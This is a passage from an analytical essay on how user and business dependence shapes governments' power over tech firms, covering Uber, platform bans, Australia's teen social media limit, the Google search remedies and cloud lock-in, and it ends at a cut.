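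The delay hurt New York even though the city won the vote. Its cap on ride-hailing cars was several times larger than its cap on yellow taxis. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, a study of Uber in American cities, states and courts, describes a common sequence in which the company successfully ignores the existing rules and the later political fight ends in separate rules for it.

### Uber in California

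Uber won its largest victory in a statewide vote in California. A state law that took effect in 2020 required companies to treat many contractors as employees, with rights to a minimum wage, sick leave and unemployment insurance. In August a judge ordered Uber and its rival Lyft to apply the law to their drivers. Both said they would suspend service in the state, and an appeals court put the order on hold hours before they were due to stop.

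The companies had meanwhile put Proposition 22 on the November ballot. It kept drivers as contractors but guaranteed them 120% of the minimum wage for time spent on trips, plus some money towards health insurance. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, and their opponents spent about $20 million. Riders who opened Uber's app saw messages predicting higher prices and longer waits if the measure failed, and some had to tap "confirm" before they could order a car. The measure passed with 58.6% of the vote, even though Joe Biden, who opposed it, won the state by a wide margin.

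In an interview with Good Authority shortly before the vote, Kathleen Thelen said several features of the United States help such campaigns, including weak unions and investors willing to fund years of losses. Those losses made Uber's threat to leave more credible, because complying might well have cost the company more than suspending the service.

The vote is weaker evidence of user loyalty than it seems. The winning side spent ten times as much as its opponents, which is a form of instrumental power, and no one can say how the vote would have gone with equal budgets. The measure also promised drivers some benefits, so people may have voted for it out of sympathy for them.

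Austin, Texas, suggests that a company can lose a vote among the people who use its service, even with heavy campaign spending and an app to reach them. In 2016 Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million there on a ballot measure to avoid fingerprint checks for drivers, and lost by 56% to 44%. Both left the city, and smaller ride-hailing firms soon took over much of the trade. Uber and Lyft returned a year later, after the Texas legislature, whose members mostly represented voters outside Austin, overruled the city.

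### When governments block a service outright

India banned TikTok overnight on 29 June 2020, along with 58 other Chinese apps, two weeks after Chinese troops had killed 20 Indian soldiers on the countries' disputed border. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, its largest market outside China. Many posted farewell videos, and people who had earned a living from the app lost that income, but there was no serious campaign to restore the app. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021.

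Opposing the ban would have meant siding with China during a border conflict, and few people wanted to. Users also found substitutes quickly. Instagram launched Reels, its own short-video feature, in India nine days after the ban, Indian companies promoted similar apps, and YouTube followed in September. Creators lost their audiences and had to start again, but viewers could get much the same entertainment elsewhere within weeks. Although the app was popular, most viewers depended on it little, in the sense used in the first section.

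Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X from 30 August to 8 October 2024, even though about 22 million Brazilians used it. The court threatened to fine anyone who got around the block 50,000 reais a day. Bluesky, a smaller rival, gained more than two million users within days, most of them Brazilian. Supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro held a large rally in São Paulo against the judge who ordered the suspension, but the polling firm AtlasIntel found the country almost evenly split over it. X gave in, paid about $5 million in fines and blocked the accounts the court had listed.

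Brazilian judges ordered blocks on WhatsApp in December 2015, May 2016 and July 2016 because the company had not given police the data they wanted. More senior judges lifted each block within about a day. Around 100 million Brazilians relied on WhatsApp to talk to their families and run small businesses. One of the judges who lifted a block said it was unreasonable to punish millions of users for the company's conduct.

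Brazil's courts tolerated a block of more than five weeks on X but of barely a day on WhatsApp, which far more people needed. The cases also differ in that X could obey the court whenever it chose, while WhatsApp said it could not read its users' encrypted messages. But the judge's reasoning shows that dependence can influence courts as well as politicians.

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, because they had not registered with the communications ministry. TikTok, which had registered, stayed online. Young people protested in large numbers in Kathmandu on 8 September, and police killed 19 people that day. The government lifted the block that night, but the next day crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

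Nepal's block on social media clearly started the protests there, but getting the platforms back was probably not the protesters' main aim. Nepal is often the first example people give when they argue that a government cannot take social media away. The block did cut families off from relatives abroad, in a country where remittances from migrant workers are worth about a quarter of the economy or more. But anger had been growing for weeks over videos of politicians' children showing off expensive clothes and holidays, and about a fifth of young people were out of work. Protesters carried signs against corruption, and they returned the day after the platforms were restored.

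The platforms' own actions gave them little leverage over the registration rule itself, and they had no part in organising the protests. Blocking 26 services at once also left people with almost no alternatives, whereas India let the largest American platforms keep running.

### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone furthest in restricting products that most of its people use. Since 10 December 2025 it has required social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The country's internet regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), considers ten platforms covered: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but there are no fines for children or parents.

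Parliament passed the law in November 2024 with support from both main parties, and a YouGov poll at the time found that 77% of Australians favoured it. None of the ten platforms left the country. Children bring in a small part of the companies' advertising revenue, so the rule cost the companies much less than leaving would have. The people who lost their accounts were too young to vote, while most parents, who could vote, wanted the limit.

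Australia's under-16 social media ban has been much harder to enforce than to pass. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* (2026) reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and another 300,000 by March. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) gives Meta's share as 1,536,000 in the first year. These figures overstate the ban's effect, since Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15 and many of the accounts must have been duplicates or out of use.

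Surveys of children give a better idea of the effect. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children before the rule took effect, and went back to about 1,000 of them in March and April 2026. These are the results for children aged 10 to 15 and their parents:

| | Before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
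| Children who agree that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agree that those without it "are missing out" | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who support the rule | 68.6% | 68.1% |

The proportion of children using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to eSafety (2026). Of the children who still had accounts, half said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Few used a VPN, software that hides a user's location, perhaps because they didn't need one.

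Other studies also show little change in use. According to the South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026), a study in the British Medical Journal found that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds still used social media three months into the rule. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a smaller study, in which researchers surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026 and found that 105 had kept or created an account. They spent about as long on social media each day as a similar group had in 2024. All these studies rely on children's own reports, and children may be less willing to admit to using social media after the government has restricted it. If so, the real decline would be even smaller than the reported one.

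In eSafety's survey, most children (65.4%) said the rule had made no difference to them. The survey found little change in their wellbeing or time spent offline, but they used messaging apps and online games more often. It is too early to judge whether the rule improves children's health, and it has had little chance to do so because most children escape it.

Public support has nevertheless held up, and the government has responded to weak compliance by seeking tougher enforcement. In June it proposed to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence from companies about what they had done (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, compared the rule to the minimum drinking age, which many teenagers also evade (*Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*, 2026).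 In October, Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

The companies' bargaining power therefore lies mostly in enforcement. To win a fine, the regulator must prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which means showing what else the platform could have done and at what cost. The platform knows much more about both. Reddit and a rights group have also challenged the law in Australia's highest court, which heard the cases in November (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)). They argue that the law restricts political communication, appealing to young people as future citizens rather than consumers.

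Other governments moved toward similar limits before they knew whether Australia's rule worked. Denmark's main parties agreed on a limit of 15 in November 2025. In January 2026 France's National Assembly voted to bar children under 15, and the following month Spain's prime minister announced a plan for a limit of 16. Indonesia began restricting under-16s in March. In August Canada said it would keep its own proposal even after Meta had agreed to new protections for children in an almost US$18 billion settlement with American states, according to Global News' *Canada stands by proposed youth social media ban after Meta U.S. settlement* (2026). If enough of these limits take effect, platforms will find it harder to treat Australia as an exception and cheaper to build one age check for many countries.

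### Why heavy users may support a limit

People may support a restriction on something they or their children use every day because they would rather quit together than alone. In experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, American students wanted about $50 to quit TikTok or Instagram alone, but many would have paid to have everyone quit.

Suppose a teenager is better or worse off depending on how many of her friends use an app. The numbers below are invented, and zero represents a world in which none of them use it.

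| | All her friends use the app | None of her friends use it |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −10 | −30 |
| She does not | −60 | 0 |

Suppose a user is 50 units better off on an app when all her friends use it, but would give up 10 units to have everybody leave, herself included. A researcher who asked only how much she would want in return for leaving on her own would hear at least 50 and conclude that she valued the app highly. Yet she might tell a pollster that she supported a limit for everyone her age. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this situation a "participation trap", because people join to avoid exclusion even when leaving together would make them better off.

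The example also shows why weak enforcement achieves so little. If each value changes linearly with the share of friends on the app, she is better off staying while more than 37.5% of them remain. With half her friends on the app, using it gives her −20 and leaving gives her −30. With 30% of them on it, using it gives her −24 and leaving gives her −18, so she leaves. A rule that removes one friend in ten therefore leads nobody else to leave, but if a rule removed two in three, the rest might leave without further enforcement.

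Australia is well short of any such point, because more than four in five children aged 10 to 15 still use social media. But fewer of them now think that everyone is on it or that those who aren't are missing out. These beliefs keep children in the trap, and they changed more than use did. The government's publicity campaign may explain some of the change, and eSafety describes the effects it measured as generally small.

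The experiments don't show that most users of every social network feel trapped. More than half of the Instagram users preferred to keep it, and a parent in Sydney deciding for a 12-year-old may see things differently from an American student. The explanation also fits Uber less well, because a ride home is worth the same to a rider whether or not her friends use the app. Limiting everyone's use wouldn't help her in the same way, though she might still welcome fewer cars on the road if she could get a ride when she needed one.

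### What separates the cases

| Case | Could users switch quickly? | Who stood to lose | How supporters presented the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, India, 2020 | Yes, within weeks | Viewers a little, creators a lot | National security | Ban stayed |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | Partly | About a tenth of the population | Obeying the courts | X complied |
| Uber, New York, 2018 | No need, as existing cars stayed | Would-be drivers | Drivers' pay and traffic | Cap passed |
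| Under-16s, Australia, 2025 | Partly | Children | Child safety | Passed, weakly enforced |
| TikTok, United States, 2024 to 2026 | Mostly | Adult viewers and creators | National security | Passed, delayed, new owners |
| Uber, New York, 2015 | Partly | Riders | Traffic | Dropped |
| Uber, California, 2020 | Partly | Riders, and drivers who feared losing work | Workers' rights | Company won |
| 26 platforms, Nepal, 2025 | No | Nearly everyone online | Legal registration | Government fell |

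Good substitutes made it much easier for India and Brazil to hold out, while Nepal had removed nearly all substitutes. But substitutes alone don't decide the outcome. American viewers could have moved to Reels or YouTube in 2025 more easily than Indian viewers could in 2020, and the president still kept TikTok running.

Who bears the losses seems to matter at least as much. Uber's riders in 2015 expected to wait longer for a car and could complain to a council that needed their votes. Australia's age limit fell on children, and New York's 2018 cap on ride-hail vehicles fell mainly on people who had not yet become drivers. Neither group had much say, and in both cases a larger group of voters expected to benefit.

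Supporters of a rule also do better when they can shift the debate away from convenience, in line with Culpepper and Thelen's distinction between consumers and citizens. They shifted it to national security in India and to drivers' poverty in New York. The security argument can fail elsewhere. Large majorities in Congress accepted the security case against TikTok, but public support for a ban never rose above 50% in Pew's polls, and Trump could drop the argument with little political damage.

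The kind of government also matters, and even among democracies some officials are less exposed to users' anger than others. All the governments in the table were elected, but India's ministers could act by order, without a vote in parliament, and Brazil's judges did not face re-election. Authoritarian governments have even less to fear from users. Russia blocked Instagram in March 2022, cutting off about 80 million people by the company's count, and many installed VPNs. Protest is dangerous in Russia, so users' silence is poor evidence that they did not mind.

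Eight cases that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference matters most. They are not a random sample either. People remember disputes in which a company fought in public or a government fell, and forget the cities that regulated Uber without much trouble. The list also leaves out rules that officials never proposed because they feared how users would react.

Studies that look beyond the best-known disputes tend to find less dramatic conflict. *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022) compares New York, Madrid and Berlin and finds that Uber often adapted its service to local rules while continuing to challenge them, which Valdez calls "contentious compliance". As a result, Uber has offered a different service in Berlin and Madrid from the one it offered in most American cities.

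Marxist Sociology's *We break it, you buy it* (2022) summarises a comparison of many American cities that Uber entered illegally. Protest by drivers and a history of strong regulation were the best predictors of a tough response. Cities that Uber entered later also responded more strongly, which the author attributes to learning from evidence of harm elsewhere, including reports of drivers assaulting passengers. But these cities also had fewer residents who already relied on Uber, so the pattern might equally reflect low dependence. Separating the two explanations would require comparing cities where Uber had been running for the same length of time but whose regulators knew different amounts about its record elsewhere.

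## Does business reliance make remedies impractical? Search and cloud

Uber's riders could complain to a councillor, but companies that rely on a technology firm can also testify in court that a proposed remedy would ruin them. A remedy is the set of steps a judge or regulator orders to undo a breach of the law. The companies' testimony matters most after a government has won its case, when the judge or regulator has to decide how much disruption is acceptable.

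### The American case against Google's search engine

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers more than $26 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine. The contracts shut out rivals, and about half of all American searches went through the defaults they covered.

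The contracts also kept data from competitors. Search engines use data on what people type and which results they click to improve, so the one with the most users improves fastest. Mehta's later opinion on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), cites an analysis of 3.7 million phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week. People searched for 93% of them only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

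The government asked for a long list of remedies, and Mehta ruled on them in September 2025:

| Remedy | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the Chrome browser | Refused | Illegal contracts did not explain enough of Google's dominance |
| Sell Android later if competition did not recover | Refused | Nobody had shown that owning Android harmed competition in search |
| Stop paying for default placement | Refused for now | Likely harm to phone makers, browser developers and consumers |
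| End exclusive contracts | Granted | Google had offered most of this itself |
| Share search data with rivals | Granted in part | Google had gained the data partly through the illegal contracts |
| Offer users a choice of search engine | Refused | Little evidence that it increases competition |

The ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's Gemini chatbot app as well as search, and Google can no longer tie its payments to a default that lasts more than a year. Approved rivals receive a single copy of part of the data in Google's search index (its database of web pages), along with some data on how users behave. They can also buy search results and advertisements from Google while they build their own systems. The judgment lasts six years.

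Reliance was only a secondary reason for the decision on Chrome. American courts require strong proof that illegal conduct created a company's dominance before they break it up, and Mehta thought Google's good engineering had contributed too much to its dominance for the government to meet that test. He added that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" because Chrome depends on Google's servers, security systems and staff.

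### Harm to the companies Google pays

Mehta agreed that banning the payments might open the market, but he refused to do so mainly because other companies had come to rely on the money.

A simplified example shows their difficulty. Suppose a browser's searches earn Google 100 in advertising, and Google pays the browser's developer 36, the same percentage it paid Apple. If a court banned these payments, the developer could keep Google as the default and receive nothing, while Google kept the full 100. The developer could instead switch to a rival. Suppose half its users then went back to Google, and the rival earned 60 for every 100 that Google would have earned from the same searches. The rival would earn 30 and, at the same percentage, pay the developer about 11.

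Apple received about $20 billion from Google in 2022 but could survive without the payments. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, might not. Its finance chief testified that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google. Mehta also expected Android phone makers to invest less in the United States, which could weaken competition with Apple and raise phone prices. He could not say that any of this would happen, but he thought the risk was "far from small" and reason enough not to ban the payments.

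The government's own remedy would have cut off Google's payments to other companies, so Google didn't have to threaten to leave, as it had in Australia. Mehta had also found that Google's illegal profits helped pay for each new round of contracts, and that the companies it paid could not afford to go elsewhere. Google's illegal conduct had thus created the reliance that later protected it from the strongest remedy.

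The government answered that the harm would be temporary. In the example, a rival might improve until it earned 90 where Google earned 100 and only a fifth of users went back to Google. The developer would then receive about 26, which is still less than before, but it could bargain with two serious search engines. Mehta replied that a court could not be "so myopic" as to ignore the harm to others in the meantime.

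Much of the evidence of that harm came from interested parties such as Apple, whose executive Eddy Cue testified that losing the payments would mean fewer new products. Reducing the payments gradually, or exempting small browser developers, would have addressed the most serious concerns with less harm to competition. Mehta said he would reconsider a ban "or a lesser remedy" if competition did not recover.

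Eugene Kimmelman, a former antitrust official, criticised the judge for identifying the payments as the central offence and then leaving them in place. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the judgment because it targeted the conduct that had made Google dominant. Both points are fair, since ending exclusivity addresses the illegal part of the contracts but Google can still outbid everyone for the same defaults. The market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 9% the day after the ruling, so investors had evidently feared a much harsher remedy.

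### What AI rivals changed

No witness at the 2023 trial on Google's conduct described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but chatbots were the first witness's main subject at the 2025 remedies hearing. Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Mehta observed that investors, who had long avoided search, were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies. That gave him hope that Google would not simply outbid a better product.

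New alternatives usually weaken a company's bargaining position, as Emerson's theory predicts. Here they also gave Judge Mehta a reason to order milder remedies, because he expected competition to achieve part of what stricter ones would have. But Google could win the new market too. Its AI summaries had already increased the number of searches by 1.5% to 2%, and in January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini models for a new version of Siri. Mehta's order allows such deals as long as they are not exclusive.

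Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision letting Google keep sharing revenue (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its illegal gains (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it won by having the better product (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

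A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, had found that Google also held illegal monopolies in the software publishers use to sell advertising. In September 2026 she too refused to order a sale and chose rules on Google's conduct instead. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now ruled that Google broke the law, yet both left it with the means to do so again. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigned for a breakup in both cases.

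### Europe's search cases

The European Commission acted earlier but has not broken Google up either. It fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and €4.34 billion in 2018, mainly for requiring phone makers to install Google Search and Chrome if they wanted Google's app store. A court later reduced the second fine slightly after rejecting the Commission's case on some of Google's payments to phone makers.

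The Commission told Google to stop imposing those conditions but let it decide how to comply. Google began charging European phone makers for its apps, reportedly up to $40 a phone, and offered money to those that still installed Search and Chrome. Most kept installing both. The phone makers were free to leave out Search and Chrome, but they still needed Google's app store and had little to gain from putting another search engine on the home screen.

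Google later added a screen on new Android phones that asked European users to choose a search engine. The economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo found that the screen barely reduced Google's market share in Europe. Its share fell much more in Russia after a similar intervention, because many Russians already liked the local search engine, Yandex. This supports Mehta's doubts about choice screens, but suggests that they can work where a good alternative exists.

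Since 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has required Google to offer such choices, treat rival services fairly in its results and share search data with competitors. The law applies to large "gatekeeper" platforms, and the Commission does not have to prove harm in each case first. The EU has thus imposed through legislation some of the remedies that American enforcers had to win at trial.

### What it costs to change cloud supplier

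Phone makers rely on Google mostly for income, but customers of cloud companies rely on them to operate at all. The two largest suppliers are Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, which rent out computing power, storage and software tools from their data centres. A customer that wants to leave one of them faces several kinds of switching cost:

- Suppliers charge fees, usually by the gigabyte, to move data out.
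- Each supplier has its own databases and programming tools, so software built on them needs rewriting.
- Staff who know one supplier's systems must learn another's.
- Customers get discounts for promising to spend a certain amount, and may have to pay the rest if they leave early.
- Some software costs more to run on a rival's cloud, particularly Microsoft's.

Consider an invented company that spends £1 million a year on cloud services and stores 500 terabytes of data. All the prices here are assumptions:

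| Cost of moving | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring the data | 5p a gigabyte | £25,000 |
| Rewriting software | 8 engineers for 9 months at £8,000 a month | £576,000 |
| Retraining | 20 people at £5,000 each | £100,000 |
| Paying both suppliers during the move | 3 months of the old bill | £250,000 |
| Total | | £951,000 |

A new supplier that charged 15% less would save the company £150,000 a year. If Microsoft's licences cost £40,000 a year more with that supplier, the saving would fall to £110,000, and the move would take almost nine years to pay for itself, which few finance directors would approve. If the company had also committed to a minimum spend with its old supplier, it would have to wait for the contract to end or pay for services it no longer used.

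Abolishing the transfer fee would shorten the wait by less than three months. Either ending the extra charge for licences or halving the engineering work would cut it to a little over six years. The fee matters much more to a company with a lot of data and few programs. Moving a 10,000-terabyte video archive would cost £500,000. The fee also matters to a company that uses two clouds at once, because the company pays it every month. Moving 100 terabytes a month between them would cost £60,000 a year.

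### How locked in are cloud customers?

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent almost two years investigating the market. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and that spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. Fewer than 1% of customers changed supplier each year. The authority published market shares for Britain and the European Economic Area as ranges, to protect commercial secrets:

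| Supplier | Basic computing and storage | Tools for building and running software |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The CMA concluded that competition was not working well. Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, which is hard to explain if customers could easily leave. The CMA calculated that prices 5% too high, for example, would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It blamed the weak competition on transfer fees, technical differences between clouds, and Microsoft's licensing. Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for its software than it charged its own cloud customers. The CMA did not object to discounts for promised spending, because rivals could profitably match them.

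The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett is more sceptical, arguing that many customers use several clouds and that the evidence of lock-in is weak. A low switching rate is ambiguous, since satisfied customers also stay, and customers told the CMA that they valued the suppliers' quality and innovation. A company can also keep its old programs on one cloud and put new ones on another, which does not count as switching. In a market that grows by 30% a year, suppliers compete hard for that new business. AWS's share of basic services fell between 2020 and 2024 while Microsoft's rose, so the leading position is not fixed.

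The CMA's evidence on the use of several clouds limits this argument. Large customers often had more than one supplier but usually spent most of their money with one, and small and medium-sized customers seldom used several. A bank that runs its payroll on Azure and its accounts on AWS has two suppliers but still cannot move either system quickly. Barnett's argument is strongest for new projects at large companies and weakest for old systems at small ones.

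### What regulators have done about it

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud suppliers to make switching easier. A supplier must let a customer leave with no more than two months' notice and normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically impossible. Until 12 January 2027 it can charge the customer only what the move costs it, and after that it can charge nothing. Suppliers of basic computing must help the customer reach a similar level of service on the new cloud, while others must publish the technical information that customers need to connect to rival services.

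The law changed the companies' behaviour before its rules applied. Google stopped charging departing customers for data transfers in January 2024, the month the Act came into force, and Amazon and Microsoft followed in March. Dropping these charges was an easy concession if most customers are like the one in the example, who would still face £926,000 of other costs.

Britain has so far relied on persuasion. The CMA's investigators recommended that its board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on their cloud services, but the board chose not to do so yet. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed to give departing customers 180 days of free data transfers, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS, and to charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that customers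 use together. They also promised direct links between their data centres. The board called for further steps and planned to review progress after six months.

The regulator saw no comparable progress on Microsoft's licences, and decided to open a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software in May 2026. In the worked example, the licence charge matters far more than the transfer fee, so Microsoft had given way on the issue that cost it less.

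Factors other than reliance may explain Britain's caution. The law firm Steptoe notes that the CMA has generally come to prefer negotiated outcomes, and that cloud customers can choose from several large suppliers. The government had also told the CMA to support economic growth, and in January 2025 it appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as the CMA's chair. Gurr took no part in the cloud decision.

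The European Commission went further with much the same evidence, and in November 2025 began investigating whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers under the DMA. The usual test includes having 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is hard to apply to cloud companies because they sell mostly to businesses. But the Commission can also designate a company after investigating its size, its market position and how hard it is for customers to leave (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*).

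On 8 December 2026 the European Commission decided that AWS and Azure were gatekeepers. Its reasons, according to *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, included "strong dependence on the two ecosystems", technical features that make switching difficult and the companies' large investments in AI. Amazon and Microsoft must let customers move data out continuously and choose freely among the software available on their clouds. They have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue if they don't.

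The designation may achieve less than intended, because legislators wrote most of the DMA for consumer platforms, and few of its rules fit cloud services. A separate investigation into whether the law suits the cloud market is still open. AWS and Azure had also led the market for nearly two decades before the Commission acted.

British and continental customers rely on the same two suppliers to a similar degree, but the Commission imposed binding rules while the CMA's board accepted voluntary steps. Dependence alone therefore cannot explain how strong a remedy is.

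### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

An outage at Microsoft showed governments some of what losing a supplier would mean. Around midday US time on 12 November, Outlook email, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services began to fail, and within an hour users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems. Microsoft said it had fully restored service two days later (ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026)). Over 430 million people use Microsoft 365. A software defect, a shift in network traffic and a shortage of servers combined to knock out more than 80% of the affected gateway servers (Komaitis' *The Internet Is Decentralised. The Infrastructure We Depend On Is Not* (2026)).

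In Britain, almost every hospital trust lost email, some staff went back to paper records, and hospitals cancelled some operations, including caesareans. Police forces could not receive crime reports online, and courts delayed trials. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reports that up to 99% of civil servants use Microsoft to communicate. But emergency departments stayed open and people could still telephone the police, so the country coped with a short failure much better than the 99% figure might suggest. A permanent loss would be a different problem, because hospitals can't run on paper for long. But the hospitals had no warning, and a government facing a planned withdrawal would have months to prepare.

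The outage made governments' dependence a political issue. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said the government could not tell her committee how much it spent on technology or with whom (UK Parliament, *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages*, 2026). Without that information, ministers would struggle to judge a supplier's threat to withdraw.

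Financial regulators had already begun to treat reliance on a supplier as a reason to supervise it. In July 2026 the British government named AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical suppliers to the financial system, putting them under the joint oversight of the Bank of England and two other regulators. Nikhil Rathi, who runs one of those regulators, said that when thousands of firms share a supplier, one failure can "reverberate across the financial system" (International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In November the government added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

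The EU has similar rules under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, and its supervisors named 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. These rules make failures less likely and help banks recover from them. They don't reduce banks' reliance on these suppliers, and may even help the suppliers win more business from banks by officially marking them as reliable.

### How far Europe has moved away from American suppliers

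European governments have talked for years about reducing their dependence on American technology, and they became more anxious in 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court, but the court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. In June a Microsoft executive told French senators that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities.

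The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has made one of the largest moves, transferring more than 40,000 government mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software by October 2025. It expected to save about €15 million in licence fees in 2026, compared with a one-off cost of about €9 million. France has built its own office tools for civil servants, La Suite, and plans to replace Teams and Zoom with its own video service across government by 2027. Denmark's digital ministry and Austria's army have also moved staff to open-source office software.

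Schleswig-Holstein expects to recover its costs within a year, while the invented company above would need almost nine. Email and word processing are much the same everywhere, and open-source versions need no licence. Programs built on AWS's own databases are far harder to move, and there has been much less progress with those. A switch to open-source office software can also be reversed. Munich spent a decade moving about 15,000 city computers to open-source systems, and its council voted in 2017 to return to Windows.

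European suppliers' share of Europe's cloud market fell from nearly 30% in 2017 to 15% in 2024, according to Kirkwood. Their revenue grew, but American companies' revenue grew faster. American companies have also responded to European worries about interference from Washington. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate cloud in Germany, with European staff and management, that customers can use without sending data abroad. This may reduce the risk of interference, but customers who use it still depend on Amazon.

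Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank, criticizes the present arrangement, but he told Breese that it would be "totally impossible" for the government to leave Microsoft and Amazon tomorrow. He wants critical services to use a couple more suppliers so that one failure does not stop them all. That would also give the government more leverage over each supplier.

### When reliance blocks a remedy

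Reliance did not stop governments from acting in either market. It weakened the remedy in the American search case, where it was the main reason Google can still pay for defaults. In cloud computing, the Commission cited reliance as grounds for designation. As with rules on cars, it matters whether a remedy takes away something people rely on. A ban on payments would have cut off Mozilla's income at once, while a right to move data takes nothing away from a hospital that stays with Microsoft.

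However, regulators who choose only painless remedies may achieve little. Free data transfers would have saved the hypothetical company only £25,000 of the £951,000 cost of leaving. The rules most likely to change the market cover licences and technical differences between clouds, but these are the rules that the companies have resisted or that engineers find hardest to write.

An older American case suggests that reliance need not rule out a strong remedy. In 1949 the Justice Department sued the telephone company AT&T to separate it from its equipment maker. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military research and equipment, wanted the company kept whole. The case ended in 1956 with an agreement that left AT&T intact but required it to license its patents. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and in 1981 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged it to drop the case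 because the armed forces depended on the network. The department continued the case, and in 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

Almost every American household relied on AT&T, and their phones still worked when the breakup took effect in January 1984. But the local companies already had their own staff, equipment and customers, and AT&T had two years to prepare. Chrome is not independent of Google in this way, which is why Mehta doubted that a buyer could run it. Regulators who want to be able to break up a company later may therefore need rules that keep its businesses separable while they are still small.

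## How companies' positions on regulation change as their products mature

Regulators may find it easiest to restrain a company while it is small, but small companies rarely want rules, whereas large ones sometimes ask for them. Critics of the technology industry often describe a life cycle in which a company launches a product without asking whether existing laws cover it, resists new laws while it grows, and calls for regulation once it dominates its market, preferably regulation it has helped to write. Uber's change from defying city rules to negotiating over them fits part of this cycle. If the pattern holds generally, a company that asks for regulation may be using its leverage rather than giving it up.

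### Why each stage would make sense

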